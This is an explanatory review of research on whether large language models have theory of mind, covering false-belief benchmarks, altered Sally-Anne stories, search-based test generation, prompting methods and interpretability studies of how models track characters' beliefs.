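Researchers can disagree about what a score means even when a test's answer key is correct. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. It can mean inferring the same mental states from people's actions as a person would, or using the same procedure to infer them. For example, a model that looked up products in an enormous table would match people's answers to multiplication problems without multiplying as they do.

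Hu and colleagues observe that most claims that models have theory of mind rely on the models' answers matching people's, while most claims against it cite failures as evidence that models use a different procedure from people. Both sides can be right. Hu and colleagues prefer to study the procedure, partly because nobody can test every behaviour that understanding other minds makes possible.

Hu and colleagues also warn that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to reasoning about minds. A harder test may add characters to remember, unfamiliar words or physical facts to work out. Written stories can also mislead, because readers assume a writer mentions things for a reason. In one item, a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labelled "video files", and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" hints that someone will be confused, but the official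 answer is that the engineer believes her boss. The researchers recommend listing such extra demands, adding control questions for them and measuring how well people do instead of assuming they get everything right.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal processing of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with some checks on Gemma-2-27B-it. They found a group of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared for out-of-date photographs, which involve no beliefs, and for tasks without natural language. These models therefore seem to treat Sally's belief partly as an outdated record, though Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models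 also do something specific to beliefs.

Street and colleagues argue that a process unlike ours can still be a real ability if it is general and robust enough. That seems right. A method for spotting outdated records would work well for Sally-Anne questions, but it might not be enough to work out why Lisa insulted the curtains.

### Predicting rock without playing paper

Someone who can predict another person's next move will normally use the prediction when choosing their own, and tests designed for people rely on this. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that researchers can't assume the same of language models, and call most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" because they test only prediction. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behaviour, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it.

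In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. If the opponent always plays rock, a player should soon settle on paper. LLaMA-2 70B predicted the opponent's moves with 97% accuracy, but its own moves were close to random.

Riemer and colleagues measured the cost as *regret*, the average number of points per round that a player loses by not playing the best reply. Over *T* rounds, with *r*ₜ the player's points in round *t* and *r*ₜ* the points from the best reply, regret per round is

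(1/*T*) Σ (*r*ₜ* − *r*ₜ).

A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play has an average regret of 1. LLaMA-2 70B's regret was 0.97, but would have been 0.05 if the model had played the best reply to its own predictions. The newer LLaMA-3 70B had a regret of 0.21 with chain-of-thought prompting. But in a separate test where the prompt revealed the opponent's next move, its regret was still 0.24.

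A reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, showed the opposite pattern. Its regret was only 0.07, although it predicted just 64% of the moves correctly. Testing only its predictions would have underestimated how well it could play, which fits the idea that tests can hide an ability. But beating an opponent that always plays rock hardly requires insight into minds, and a simple learning program with no language model had a regret of 0.08. Against a less predictable opponent that reacted to previous moves, the reasoning model's regret rose to 0.91.

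"Broken" is too strong a word for tests of models that only advise people. Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction may be enough when a person makes the decision. Their results matter more for models that act on their own, because a high score on story questions could give people false confidence in those models.

### Questions that are easier than they look

The main objection to the view that models already have the ability is that the tests they pass may not require it. Hu and colleagues give the example of Anne, who leaves her fork in the kitchen before Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually kept there. LLaMA2-70B's success on the faux pas test shows that a shortcut can produce a near-perfect score. Models' scores in Kosinski's study also fell after he revised his tasks and added the true-belief versions,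 which suggests that the earlier tasks had been too easy.

Strachan and colleagues raise the possibility that language models may not share people's difficulty with false-belief questions. People have to set aside what they themselves know, but a model has no viewpoint of its own in the story. This can't fully explain how models perform, because some evidently do have trouble setting the facts aside. GPT-3 tended to name the beans' latest location, much as three-year-olds name the place where the ball really is.

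Kosinski's study stands up best to the objection, because a model that only named a likely place or assumed that everyone was mistaken would fail his controls. The results on beliefs about beliefs are more vulnerable. You et al. found that no statement above third order, as Street et al. count orders, required a separate event for each layer of belief, so a model could often judge a long chain of "thinks" and "wants" by working through a shorter one. People could take the same shortcuts, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether people or models could handle the full chain.

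## The view that models recognise familiar test stories

The correct answer to the Sally-Anne story is always that the person who left the room will look where the object used to be. Because the story and its answer are widely available online, a model could learn the two together and pass the test without working out what anyone believes.

New stories with the same logic, such as those Strachan and colleagues wrote, can show that a model hasn't just memorised particular test items. But the model may still have learned a general pattern, and give the usual answer to any story in which someone leaves and an object moves. To test for this, researchers have to keep the plot and change a detail so that the usual answer is wrong.

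### The transparent bag

Shortly after Kosinski first claimed that theory of mind may have emerged in language models, Ullman tested GPT-3.5 on altered versions of Kosinski's stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (February 2023). The model answered directly, and Ullman recorded the probability it gave to each possible next word.

In the original popcorn story, Sam can't see inside the bag, so the label "chocolate" is her only evidence. In Ullman's version, the bag is made of transparent plastic, and the story says that its contents are visible. Sam can now see the popcorn, and people trust their eyes over a label, so she should believe the bag contains popcorn. A model that has learned that the character in such stories believes the label will still answer "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

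The model did better when it had to complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. It preferred "popcorn", by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper reported "chocolate" for this sentence too, which Ullman later traced to an extra space in the prompt. A single story is weak evidence either way if an extra space can reverse the answer.

Ullman tried eight alterations. Four were to the story about Sam's bag, and four were to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work, and John comes home. The last column shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer about what the character believes.

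| Alteration | What changes | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| 1B | Sam can't read | chocolate | 98% |
| 1C | A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | chocolate | 97% |
| 1D | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| 2A | The containers are transparent | first container | 94% |
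| 2B | The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | basket | 97% |
| 2C | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | basket | 97% |
| 2D | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% |

The last result is the most damaging because Mark put the cat in the box himself, and nothing in the story would make him forget doing so.

Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right but fails at 213 × 261, nobody should say it has learned to multiply with 99% success. The comparison is fair only if the altered stories require no additional skills, and Ullman acknowledged that some failures might come from misunderstanding the scene or the difference between "in" and "on".

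### Better at the classic story, worse at the altered one

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) extended these alterations to all 40 of Kosinski's original stories. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. The models chose between answer options without writing out any reasoning.

On the original moved-object stories, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97.5%. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on them instead of in them. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so GPT-4 was consistently giving the answer that was correct for the original stories. An older GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, had scored 67% and 71% on the same two alterations. On questions about the person who moved the object, text-davinci-002 scored 94% and GPT-4 scored 69%.

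GPT-3, the older model, may have scored well on these altered stories because it tended to name the object's latest location, as it did with James's beans, and the latest location is the right answer to all of them. The results may therefore not show a habit growing stronger as models improve, although they look that way.

In one of Shapira and colleagues' examples, Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen the move. Natalie doesn't leave or look away in the story, so ChatGPT seems to have added that detail from the usual plot.

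Shapira and colleagues also tried to find out whether the models had seen test questions in training by comparing their scores on SocialIQA's public test questions with their scores on a set that its creators had kept secret. They found no significant difference and called the result inconclusive. It is also weak evidence about false-belief stories, which are far more widely published than SocialIQA questions.

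### What GPT-4 missed about the container

A model could fail the transparent-container story because it doesn't connect "transparent" with what the character sees and knows, rather than because it relies on a memorised plot. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by adding the missing steps to the story one at a time. They gave each version of 14 stories 20 times to the June 2023 GPT-4, which answered directly. Guessing between the two options would score 50%.

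| Wording | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining what "transparent" means didn't help at all. Stating that the character recognised the contents helped most. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, since the improved versions are no closer to the classic story than the failed ones. They also conclude that its ability was less robust than a person's. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, also notes that spelling out such implications resolves many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

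GPT-4's 90% is less impressive than it looks, because the added sentence nearly states the answer. The result does show that GPT-4 could give something other than the usual answer when the text contradicted it clearly enough. With the same sentence added, GPT-3.5 reached only 54%.

### A search for stories that a model fails

Hand-written alterations cover only the cases that somebody thinks of. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built a program called ExploreToM that searches for stories a given model gets wrong. It works as follows:

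1. A language model suggests a setting, with characters, rooms, an object and containers.
2. The program builds stories from a fixed list of events, such as entering, leaving, moving the object or telling someone about it. Someone may also watch in secret or be distracted. Each event has rules for updating the facts, what each character believes, and what each believes the others believe.
3. The program extends an unfinished story by three events at a time, up to 15 in all. It writes questions about each extension and takes the answers from its own records, so no language model is involved in the answer key.
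4. The model under test answers the questions. The program also tries 50 random continuations, to estimate how likely the story is to meet the researchers' requirements, such as the number of people.
5. The program continues from the most promising unfinished story and repeats the process, evaluating up to 50 stories in each search.

The most promising story *s* is the one with the lowest value of

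*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + 0.1 × (1 − *p*),

where *g*(*s*) is the model's accuracy so far and *p* is the share of continuations that meet the requirements. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions about one story correctly, and 30 of its 50 continuations qualify. Its value is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44. A story with 60% accuracy scores at least 0.60 even if every continuation qualifies, so the program continues with the first. This method is called A* search.

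In one of the resulting stories, Sarah and David are in a study. Sarah puts a prototype in a metal cabinet, David leaves, and Mark comes in and moves it to a wooden chest. GPT-4o correctly answered that David would look in the cabinet and Mark in the chest. But it made the same mistake ChatGPT made about Natalie's ring, answering that Sarah would look in the cabinet although she had never left the room.

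In late 2024, Sclar and colleagues tested three models, none of them reasoning models, and asked for short answers. The first column gives the lowest and highest average scores across 18 kinds of story, for first-order belief questions only. The second column gives scores on a random sample of all belief questions, including second-order ones, about the stories found for each model.

| Model | Lowest to highest, by kind of story | Random sample |
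|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% to 77% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% to 75% | 57% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0% to 53% | 30% |

The usually quoted figures of 9% and 0% are the worst results from a search designed to find bad ones, so they don't show how often a model fails on ordinary stories. But the failures aren't just flukes of the search, because GPT-4o scored only 68% on stories chosen to defeat Llama. The answer key also seems sound, since it matched human judgements 99% of the time in a check of 100 questions. The StorySim benchmark gives a fairer picture of performance on unfamiliar stories. On random stories as long as Sally-Anne, scores fell from 100% to 75% for GPT-4 and to 87% for DeepSeek R1.

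Familiarity can't explain all the ExploreToM failures. GPT-4o scored 58% on questions whose answer depends on which character they are about, but only 37% on questions whose answer is the same for every character. The second kind doesn't require distinguishing one character's mental state from another's, so some of the difficulty must come from following the events.

### New alterations for reasoning models

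Apart from DeepSeek R1 in the StorySim test, all the models discussed so far answered without long reasoning and date from 2024 or earlier. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested four reasoning models: GPT-5 on its high-reasoning setting, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. It also tested Claude with its thinking switched off.

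Every model got full marks on the classic first-order Sally-Anne stories. Only Grok 3 mini lost marks on the second-order stories, for mixing up what two characters knew. The models were also nearly perfect on the "strange stories" test, making mistakes only on sarcasm and double bluff. On a test of long chains of mental states, Claude scored 100% with thinking and 92% without it.

Newer models may have been trained on Ullman's paper, so de Haan and colleagues wrote a new story for each of his alterations. An answer earned full marks if it and the reasoning were right, and half marks if it came close or if the model changed its answer when asked to explain. The table averages the two questions in each type. The researchers also wrote a story for type 2D but gave no scores for it.

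| Alteration | Claude, thinking | Claude, no thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: transparent box | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1B: can't read the sign | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 1C: trusted friend | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 1D: wrote the label | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 2A: transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
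| 2B: on, not in | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2C: told of the move | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude scored 100% with thinking and 70% without, excluding 2A and 2B. In the 1D story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes the label himself, then reads "nike shoes" on it. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected its answer.

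That follow-up question makes the comparison uneven. Claude without thinking had to explain its answer afterwards, which gave it a chance to correct a mistake or abandon a right answer. When Claude used thinking, the researchers graded its reasoning summary instead. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that such differences in treatment may have affected the scores, and that Claude with thinking switched off is not the same as the model before its reasoning training. Thinking plausibly improves performance, but these differences make it uncertain by how much.

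The study is also small, with one story and at most two scored questions for each type. Every score on a single question is 0, a half or 1, which is what one graded answer would give, so the results don't show how much a model's answers vary. Outside 2A and 2B, GPT-5 failed completely only once, on a question about which way a driver who can't read a road sign would turn, which can't be known from the story.

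The new stories also stay close to Ullman's plots, so a model that had learned his alterations could recognise them. Success on types other than 2A and 2B therefore doesn't prove that a model understood the characters. The scores are better evidence of a problem with 2A and 2B, since four of the five models scored zero on both.

### The flower on the suitcase

In the story for 2B, Adu and Lin are in a room with a flower, a suitcase and a chest. Adu puts the flower on the chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto the suitcase and leaves for a swimming class. Adu returns to the room, and the story states that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. The models were asked where he will look for the flower and where he thinks it is.

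Until Adu opens the door, this is the Sally-Anne story, and he believes the flower is on the chest. The flower is in plain view on top of the suitcase, so he should see it as soon as he looks, and the expected answer is the suitcase. If it were inside the chest or the suitcase, he would keep his earlier belief after entering.

Claude's reasoning summary listed every event correctly, included the fact that Adu didn't know about the move, and labelled the story a "classic false belief task". Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest. The summary didn't mention what Adu would see when he came in.

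De Haan and colleagues don't think this shows that Claude had memorised a pattern. They argue that the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the room. A person imagines Adu walking in and sees the flower at once, while a language model has to work out from words alone that an object is usually hidden in a suitcase but visible on one. The researchers also point to a story in which a bag of flour has exploded in a kitchen and the father comes in saying how clean everything is. Claude and Grok 3 mini answered that he hadn't noticed the mess, which anyone imagining the scene would find hard to believe.

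The results for transparent containers fit this argument fairly well. In 1A, the story states outright that the box's contents are visible, and three of the four reasoning models got full marks. In 2A, the flower goes from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, and the reader has to realise that Adu can see it.

Yet Claude's summary goes straight from Adu's ignorance to the usual answer, as one would expect if the plot had prompted that answer. It doesn't look like a failed attempt to picture the room. A summary is limited evidence, though, because it may leave out part of the reasoning, and de Haan and colleagues caution that even a full reasoning trace may not show why a model gave its answer.

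De Haan and colleagues reprint benchmark scores from a 2025 paper led by Hyunwoo Kim that are a further sign of the pattern. On a reworded version of ToMi, the reasoning model o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the opposite problem, scoring 39% on false-belief questions and 81% on true-belief ones. o1-preview seems to have treated many characters as mistaken when they weren't. Some of its apparent errors may be due to mistakes in the answer key, since You and colleagues found faults in the original ToMi.

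Models must have learned more than a fixed story pattern. In 2C, Adu leaves, Lin moves the flower and Adu returns, just as in the classic plot, but all four reasoning models took account of the phone call and got full marks. Sahin and colleagues provide different evidence from inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They isolated the internal signal that marks a record as out of date and added it while the model answered questions about beliefs. A signal taken from stories about photographs shifted the answers slightly more than one taken from belief stories, and a signal taken from Python code shifted them about three quarters as much. A memorised Sally-Anne plot would not explain why a signal from code changes answers about beliefs. But a model with a general mechanism for spotting outdated records could still miss that Adu's record is no longer outdated once he sees the flower.

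### People fail the same two alterations

Ullman assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested that assumption on 757 people, who each answered one question. People did well when a character had heard about the move or when the question was about the person who made it. But they often failed when the containers were transparent (type 2A) or the object was on them instead of in them (type 2B), and the reasoning models also failed these two types. GPT-4 failed both, along with the version in which the character had heard about the move.

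Strachan and colleagues point out that in these two types, the character's belief changes only after the return to the room, while in the others it is settled before then. People may stop updating their understanding of the story when the character returns because they recognise the kind of story, or they may overlook that the object is visible. Strachan and colleagues could not tell which explanation applied, for people or for models.

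The wording may partly explain these failures. People don't usually "look for" something they can already see, and saying that Adu doesn't know what happened suggests that he is still mistaken. Ullman's version of 2B adds that John looks around the room, but de Haan and colleagues left that sentence out, so "chest" is a more defensible answer to their version. The omission can't fully explain the failures, because people also failed a version that included the sentence.

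De Haan and colleagues had no human baseline for their own stories, so the models' scores of zero on 2A and 2B are poor evidence that they lack an ability people have. The scores better support the view that a familiar plot can lead models, and possibly people, to the wrong answer.

A control question about whether Adu can see the flower when he enters the room could help separate the two explanations. If the model answers no, it has failed to work out the scene. If it answers yes but still predicts that Adu will go to the chest, it has the information it needs, so the familiar plot is the more likely cause of the error.

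## The view that models lose track of which character knows what

In the story about the flower, Claude listed every event correctly and still got Adu's belief wrong. Some researchers think models typically fail this way because they follow the plot but don't keep a separate, up-to-date record of what each person knows. A reader of the office story needs one record of where the keys are and one for where each of Ruth, Omar and Lena thinks they are. A model that merges these records will tend to say where the keys really are when asked where someone thinks they are. If that is the problem, models should do much better when something else keeps the records for them.

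### Keeping the records outside the model

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, tried this with a program called SymbolicToM. The program stores facts as graphs, in which a link might connect "keys" to "drawer". It keeps one graph for the real world, one for each character's beliefs, and one for what each character thinks each other character believes, so the office story would need ten graphs.

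SymbolicToM reads a story one sentence at a time. When Omar moves the keys, a language model generates the result, "The keys are on the shelf", and the program adds it to the graph of the real world. The program then counts as witnesses everyone whom the graph links to the same place. Omar and Lena are in the office and Ruth is out, so it updates Omar's graph, Lena's graph and the graphs of what each thinks the other believes, but no graph that involves Ruth. Finally, it deletes the old location from the updated graphs.

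To find out where Omar thinks Ruth thinks the keys are, the program picks the graph of what Omar thinks Ruth believes. It gives the language model only the story sentences that correspond to that graph and asks, "Where are the keys?" The model reads that Ruth put them in the drawer and answers "drawer", without having to consider anyone's beliefs.

On ToMi, SymbolicToM raised GPT-3's average accuracy by 38 points, to 92%. Sclar and colleagues also wrote new stories in which one person leaves, a second moves an object while a third watches, and the third later moves it again unseen. With SymbolicToM, accuracy on second-order questions about these stories rose from 62% to 100% for GPT-4 and from 36% to 84% for LLaMA-13B. GPT-3.5 rose from 0% to 100%, but it had scored zero because it refused to answer. A smaller GPT-3 model trained on 6,000 ToMi examples scored 98.5% on ToMi but only 68% on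 the new stories, so it had learned ToMi's patterns more than how to track beliefs.

These gains show that the models could read an answer off a good record. They are weaker evidence that missing records caused the original failures, because SymbolicToM also shortens the story and turns a question about what a character thinks into a question about keys. Almost any explanation of the failures would predict that these changes help. The external solver for HopToM by You and colleagues also takes over the tracking, so it raises the same difficulty.

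A fairer test is to have the model keep its own records. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reduces SymbolicToM to two prompts. The model first writes a line for each change, with the time, the person, the belief and the evidence for it, and then answers from those notes. How well this worked compared with other prompting methods varied by model.

### Who saw the move, and what follows from it

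Working out what a character believes takes at least two steps. A reader has to notice that Ruth didn't see Omar take the keys out of the drawer, and then conclude that she thinks they are still there. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested the steps separately by labelling who perceived each sentence in ToMi stories and each remark in FANToM conversations.

The eight models Jung and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, were fairly good at the first step, identifying who had perceived what. On average they named the right people for 78% of the ToMi sentences and 93% of the FANToM remarks, and they did about as well in false-belief stories as in true-belief ones. When the researchers then gave the models the correct list of who had perceived what, their answers to the usual belief questions hardly improved.

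Removing every sentence describing something the character hadn't perceived did help. The table compares the two set-ups on a corrected version of ToMi. In both, the models had perfect information about who saw what.

| Model | False belief: full story | False belief: only what the character perceived | True belief: full story | True belief: only what the character perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
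| GPT-4 Turbo | 72% | 99% | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 99% | 85% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 98% | 81% | 68% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 61% | 97% | 89% | 76% |

Jung and colleagues conclude that the models lacked *inhibitory control*, the ability to ignore irrelevant information while pursuing a goal. Psychologists consider this ability important for the development of theory of mind in children. The models had the information that the character missed the move, but the move was still in the text, and it affected their answers.

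This narrows the view considerably, because in simple stories the models mostly kept track of who was in the room but failed to use that information to work out what each person believed.

Losing track of who knows what can't easily explain the true-belief scores. Removing sentences lowered these scores for four of the five models, and GPT-4o got a third of the questions wrong even though the remaining text contained nothing the character didn't know. SymbolicToM did better on true-belief questions, and Jung and colleagues suspect this is because it asks where the object *is* and never mentions what anyone thinks.

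The filter also helped less on FANToM's conversations. On the false-belief questions, where a model gets credit only if it answers a whole set correctly, the filter raised GPT-4o's score from 1% to 57%, but Claude 3 Sonnet reached only 6% and Mixtral 4%.

### Stating what a character doesn't know

In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) took the opposite approach, leaving the whole story in view and stating what each character doesn't know. In a preliminary test, they edited the ToMi stories by putting the character's name and "does not know that" before every event the character had missed. The office story would then include the sentence "Ruth does not know that Omar moved the keys to the shelf." Scores rose substantially on false-belief questions and didn't fall on true-belief questions. Like the sentence Pi and colleagues added to the story about the transparent container, the new text supplies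 much of what the model would otherwise have to infer.

PICTURE itself keeps the story unchanged and prompts the model to work out what the character does and doesn't know, then think step by step. Jeon and Lee tested it with four models from 2023 and 2024 on three benchmarks. On false-belief questions, it beat the best rival prompting method by 7.3 points on average. GPT-4o got 53% of FANToM's false-belief questions right when answering directly, 77% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and 92% with PICTURE. These figures score each answer separately, unlike the all-correct scores above.

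Jeon and Lee also read GPT-3.5's reasoning on 50 false-belief questions. With an older prompt, in which the model had to delete whatever the character had missed, it kept events it should have deleted in 18% of cases and deleted events the character knew about in 30%. With PICTURE, the corresponding errors fell to 2% and 6%. So the model could often work out who knew what, but having to report this by deleting events led it to make mistakes.

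In 50 questions that GPT-3.5 still got wrong with PICTURE, 80% of its answers described the character's perspective incorrectly, for example by confusing the order in which people left and objects moved. The rest skipped a step, such as someone's exit. This was common in second-order questions, perhaps because the prompt asks about one person's knowledge and these questions involve two people's.

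### Listing every belief in a story

A correct answer to one question doesn't show that a model has kept track of what every character knows. Alice and Bob are in a room with a box and a basket. Alice puts a ball in the box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to the basket. A model that correctly says Bob will look in the box may still be wrong about what Alice thinks he believes.

Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, therefore ask models to write out the beliefs themselves. Their benchmark has 895 short stories from an older collection called ToMBench, with 22,343 statements about what is true and what each character believes. In the first stage, a model reads a story and lists the facts, every character's beliefs, and their beliefs about one another's beliefs. In the second, it receives the reference list and labels each statement in seven ways:

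- how many minds it stacks
- whether it is true
- whether one person, several people or everyone has access to it
- whether the story states or only implies it
- what it is about, such as a place or an emotion
- how the person came to believe it, for example by seeing or being told
- whether anything special applies, such as deception

The first stage uses a score called *F1*, which combines *precision*, the share of the model's statements that match the reference list, with *recall*, the share of the reference list that the model found. If precision is *P* and recall is *R*,

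F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Suppose the reference list for Alice and Bob has six entries, and two models produce these lists:

| Reference entry | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| The ball was in the box | listed | listed |
| Bob left | listed | missing |
| The ball is now in the basket | listed | listed |
| Alice thinks it is in the basket | listed | missing |
| Alice thinks Bob thinks it is in the box | missing | missing |
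| Bob thinks it is in the box | wrong: "basket" | listed |

The first model made five statements, four of which match, so its precision is 4/5, its recall is 4/6, and its F1 is 73%. The second made three statements, all correct, so its precision is 3/3, its recall is 3/6, and its F1 is 67%. The first model scores higher even though it got Bob's belief wrong and the second got it right. F1 measures how complete and accurate the whole list is, so a model can score low by leaving out things that hardly matter.

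Bawatneh and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 using prompts that set out the steps but gave no solved examples. The best F1 was 57.69% and the best labelling accuracy was 85.95%.

| Model | Listing beliefs (F1) | All labels | Who has access | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.7% | 78.5% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56.0% | 81.1% | 74.6% | 62.8% |
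| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.0% | 86.0% | 71.3% | 87.6% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 54.1% | 84.7% | 74.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.6% | 79.2% | 73.9% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.2% | 79.6% | 67.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.4% | 64.3% | 57.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4% | 62.7% | 56.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5 | not scored | 82.9% | 66.9% | 83.4% |

Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that models can follow the events of a story but struggle to work out which information each person has. Every model was worse at listing characters' beliefs than at listing facts. In the second stage, errors were concentrated in judging who has access to a fact and what the story implies. Judging access was the more consistent weakness, because all nine models scored below their own averages on it, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 scored slightly above theirs on what is stated or implied.

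The scores depend heavily on two other models. People wrote the reference lists for only 21 stories, which were used to calibrate the method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced the lists and labels for all 895 stories in the benchmark. Bawatneh and colleagues chose it because its lists came closest to the human ones, but even with solved examples in its prompt, its F1 against them was only 72.88%. Its labels matched people's 93.62% of the time. GPT-5 decided which statements matched in the first stage, so it has no score there. It agreed with human judges in 72.03% of cases.

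Some of the shortfall in the best score, 57.69%, therefore comes from the judge, and some from differences in how finely Claude and the other models divide up a story, so the score doesn't mean that models miss four in ten of the beliefs a person would find. There is no human score for comparison. According to the *OmniToM* project page, the gap between the two stages is a sign that models use a belief record better than they build one. That may be true, but the two scores aren't on the same scale, because one is an F1 score for an open-ended list and the other is an accuracy score for choosing among a few labels.

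The drop from facts to beliefs is better evidence, since both were measured with the same judge and the same source of reference lists. But beliefs are often only implied, which leaves more room for disagreement. According to the project page, access and implied content are the most contested of the seven labels, which suggests that some of the "errors" are reasonable differences of opinion.

The results by story type also count against the idea that outdated beliefs are the main problem. Gemma 3 27B had its highest F1, 72%, on false-belief stories and its lowest, 45%, on stories in which someone drops a hint.

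### How a model connects a person with a fact

Other researchers have looked for the records inside models. In a 2024 experiment described by Van Duijn and colleagues, Zhu and others trained simple programs called probes to read the attention heads of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B during false-belief stories. The probes could tell the main character's belief apart from the real state of affairs, so both were present in the model at once. A probe can't show how the model produced this information.

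Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced a mechanism from the story to the answer. In their stories, two people each fill a container with a drink. Take a story in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see the other. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The model works it out roughly like this:

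1. It gives each person, container and drink an internal marker, an *ordering ID*, for whether it came first or second in the story.
2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the markers for Bob and the bottle next to the marker for the first drink. This ties the person, the object and its contents together. It does the same for Carla, the cup and the coffee.
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the markers for Bob and the bottle to the end of the prompt, where it has to produce an answer.
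4. It looks back for the place where the same two markers are stored together, and retrieves the marker for the first drink.
5. It uses that marker to look back again, and this time retrieves the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a *lookback*. If the story also says that Bob can observe Carla, the model creates a marker for that relationship. A third lookback uses the marker to retrieve information about Carla, so that the model can answer what Bob believes is in her cup. If the story doesn't say that Bob can observe Carla, the right answer is "unknown".

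The evidence comes from copying parts of the model's internal state from one story to another. In one test by Prakash and colleagues, the right answer was "coffee" for the first story and "tea" for the second, which had different drinks and listed its people and containers in the opposite order. They copied the model's state at the end of the second prompt into the same point in the first. When they copied it from a late stage of processing, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word. When they copied it from an earlier stage, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The copied state must have held something like "the drink mentioned first", which the model then used to find "beer" in the first story.

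This is strong evidence that a model can systematically keep track of who knows what. The results were consistent across 80 stories, mainly for Llama 3 70B, with further tests on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-14B. But the model had answered all 80 stories correctly, so they show only how it succeeds. Each story had just two people and two objects. Nobody interfered with anyone else's container, so a character may not know what is in one but doesn't hold an outdated belief about it. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism when they tested on BigToM, a benchmark with more natural stories.

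Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models text in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. The part of the models' internal state that held a colour did not mark whether it was the believed colour or the real one, and changing that part affected answers about Anna's belief and answers about the real cup almost equally. A separate part, active where the model reads the question, selected either the belief or the fact. When the researchers removed OLMo-2-7B's belief-selecting component, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero.

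A model built this way could store Anna's belief correctly and still report the real colour because it selected the wrong record. That would resemble what Jung and colleagues found: models correctly identified who had missed the move but answered as if everyone had seen it. Steele and colleagues also found that models usually give the real colour when completing a sentence such as "The cup is", which mentions neither belief nor reality. But they studied models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one-line stories, and nobody has shown that faulty selection explains the errors of larger models on longer stories.

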